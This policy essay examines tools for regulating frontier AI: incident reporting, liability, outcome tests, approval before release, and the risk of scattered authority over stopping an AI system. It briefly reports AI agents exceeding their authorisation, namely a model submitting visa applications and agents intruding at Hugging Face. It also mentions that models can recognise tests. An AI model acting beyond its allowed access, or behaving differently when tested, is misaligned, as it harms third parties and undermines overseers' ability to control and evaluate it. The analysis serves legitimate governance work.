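Incident reports let a regulator get evidence without waiting for an audit. According to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this incident prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

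Small incidents like this, like leaks at a refinery, can be frequent enough to reveal a growing danger before a disaster. But a reporting duty helps only with the incidents that reach the regulator in a usable form. Suppose a developer recognizes half of its incidents, reports 80% of those, and gives enough detail to act on in half of its reports. The regulator can then act on only 20% of the incidents (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). Even an honest company can miss a reporting deadline if it is slow to recognize an incident, as OpenAI was with its agents' unauthorized traffic.

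Heavy fines for the incidents themselves could lower that share further by discouraging companies from looking for them, which one expert thought had happened in the power industry. The task force's leaders warned developers about "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". If penalties focus on those failures, hiding an incident would be riskier for a developer than finding it.

### Why liability and outcome tests are weak for the largest harms

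Liability's advantage over the other tools is that it leaves the choice of controls to the developer, which usually knows its models best. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability reduces harm even if the vendor reveals as little as possible. It could work for moderate-sized accidents. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defense. If such claims succeed, developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, which would also make a more serious escape less likely.

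A developer's incentive to prevent a disaster stops growing once the damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster would cost the world $20 trillion. Lowering the chance of that disaster by 1 in 1,000 is worth $20 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the developer's owners, who can't lose more than the company. If a control that achieves this costs $5 billion, the owners would lose money by buying it, even though it is worth far more than its price to society.

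The European Union's revised product liability law covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but Burnat and Davidson note that a claimant must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. That link may be hard to prove, because a person who made a weapon with a model's help may also have used textbooks and a rival's model. And if a harm has never happened, developers, insurers and courts have no record from which to estimate its probability. A developer whose managers believe the probability is zero won't spend anything to avoid even an enormous penalty.

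An outcome test requires a result and leaves the method open. It can be the best rule for frequent harms. For example, a regulator could hire experts to attack a developer's filters and require that no more than a stated share of their attempts succeed. The developer would then have to find controls that work, whether or not they are familiar.

Developers have no results to count for disasters that have never happened. An inspector who watched a refinery for ten years without an explosion would have learned almost nothing about its risk. Testing a model in simulated situations provides more data, but still not enough. To be 95% confident that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would have to see it complete about three million tasks without a failure. A model that passed could still fail up to 1,000 times in a billion real tasks. The calculation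 also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but some models can recognize tests.

Failed tests are more informative than passed ones, because a single successful attack proves that a safeguard can be defeated. A failed test can therefore justify delaying a release, even when passing it would prove little.

A power to block releases avoids some of the problems with liability, because the developer loses money before any harm occurs, and it can afford the loss. Approval under the MONITOR Act would therefore probably influence the choice of controls more than an equally large fine that might come years later. But the regulator's tests would have to cover the right hazards, and developers would learn to prepare for those tests. Wrongly delaying a safe model would also deprive users of its benefits.

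A rule requiring approval before release wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only to build the next one. Government evaluators inside the companies might cover it, and so might limits on how fast capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act includes those measures, but most of its provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Anthropic has said it expects the pace of AI progress to double, so by then the law's description of the hazard could be several generations of models out of date.

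### Whether more regulation could reduce control

Frimpong raises a more basic objection, that regulation can leave organizations with less control over their AI. The paper describes four ways this could happen: authority gets split among departments, committees without power multiply, control passes to outside suppliers, and decisions stall. In one example, an AI system helps a bank decide on loans. Technical staff run it, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers handle liability, a data team looks after the records, and managers use the results. If the system starts rejecting good customers, each group may wait for another to switch it off.

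The hypothesis is untested, and Frimpong does not expect the effect in every organization. Evidence from Sarbanes–Oxley counts against it, since small companies exempt from the law's outside audits seem to have left more weaknesses unfixed. Part of the argument also applies poorly to frontier developers, which build their own models and depend less on suppliers than a bank does.

Scattered authority is still a danger under the accord. A company could have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and each could reasonably assume that another would stop a dangerous training run. The accord makes the committee responsible for making sure the company fixes faults, but a committee that meets every few months can't stop an agent within minutes.

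Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy that adds little bureaucracy. A developer would publish the name of the person who can stop a system, the date the arrangement began, figures such as the number of decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had used or tested the power to stop the system. An outsider can check all of these except perhaps the figures, and observing a test would come close to measuring control itself. The person would need protection, because someone whose bonus depends on the launch may hesitate to use the power. Managers might also game the figures by recording trivial challenges.

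Such tests could also provide evidence about Frimpong's hypothesis. Observers could time how long several developers took to stop a harmless test agent before a new law took effect, then repeat the exercise a year later. If the typical time rose from 10 minutes to 40 because more people had to approve the decision, the hypothesis would gain some support. With so few frontier developers, the result would be suggestive at best, though still better evidence than anyone has now.

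### Whether new lists would age like the old ones

A law that prescribed today's best controls might keep them in use after they became obsolete, as some rules did with password expiry. Suppose a regulator lists 20 controls and each has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete in any year. If nobody revises the list for five years, about eight will be obsolete (20 × (1 − 0.9⁵)). If the regulator revises it every year, about two will be obsolete by each revision. Controls on AI may go out of date faster, since developers replace their models within months.

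The danger is greater for some controls than for others. Limiting who can copy a model's weights will probably make sense for as long as thieves want them. A particular test of whether a model can help make a virus may become useless as soon as every new model passes it. A regulator could put controls that are likely to last into binding rules and keep those that may soon be outdated in guidance that it can change quickly.

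The regulator could also write down the attack or failure that each control is meant to prevent. Anyone could then challenge a control with evidence that it no longer prevents it, and a developer could propose a substitute that works better. The payment-card standard now works a little like this, since it accepts continuous analysis of accounts in place of password expiry. The researchers who found gaps in three security standards had trouble getting anyone to respond, so the regulator would need to provide a place to send challenges and set a deadline for answering them.

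Frequent revision would take up developers' time and give them more opportunities to lobby for weaker rules. Auditors would also have to retrain whenever the list of controls changed. One German company was still trying to persuade its auditor to accept the end of password expiry three years after the national agency had changed its advice. If every control had an expiry date, a good one could lapse because the regulator was too busy to renew it. It would be safer to keep each control in force until the regulator had reviewed it, but require the regulator to publish the evidence for keeping it.
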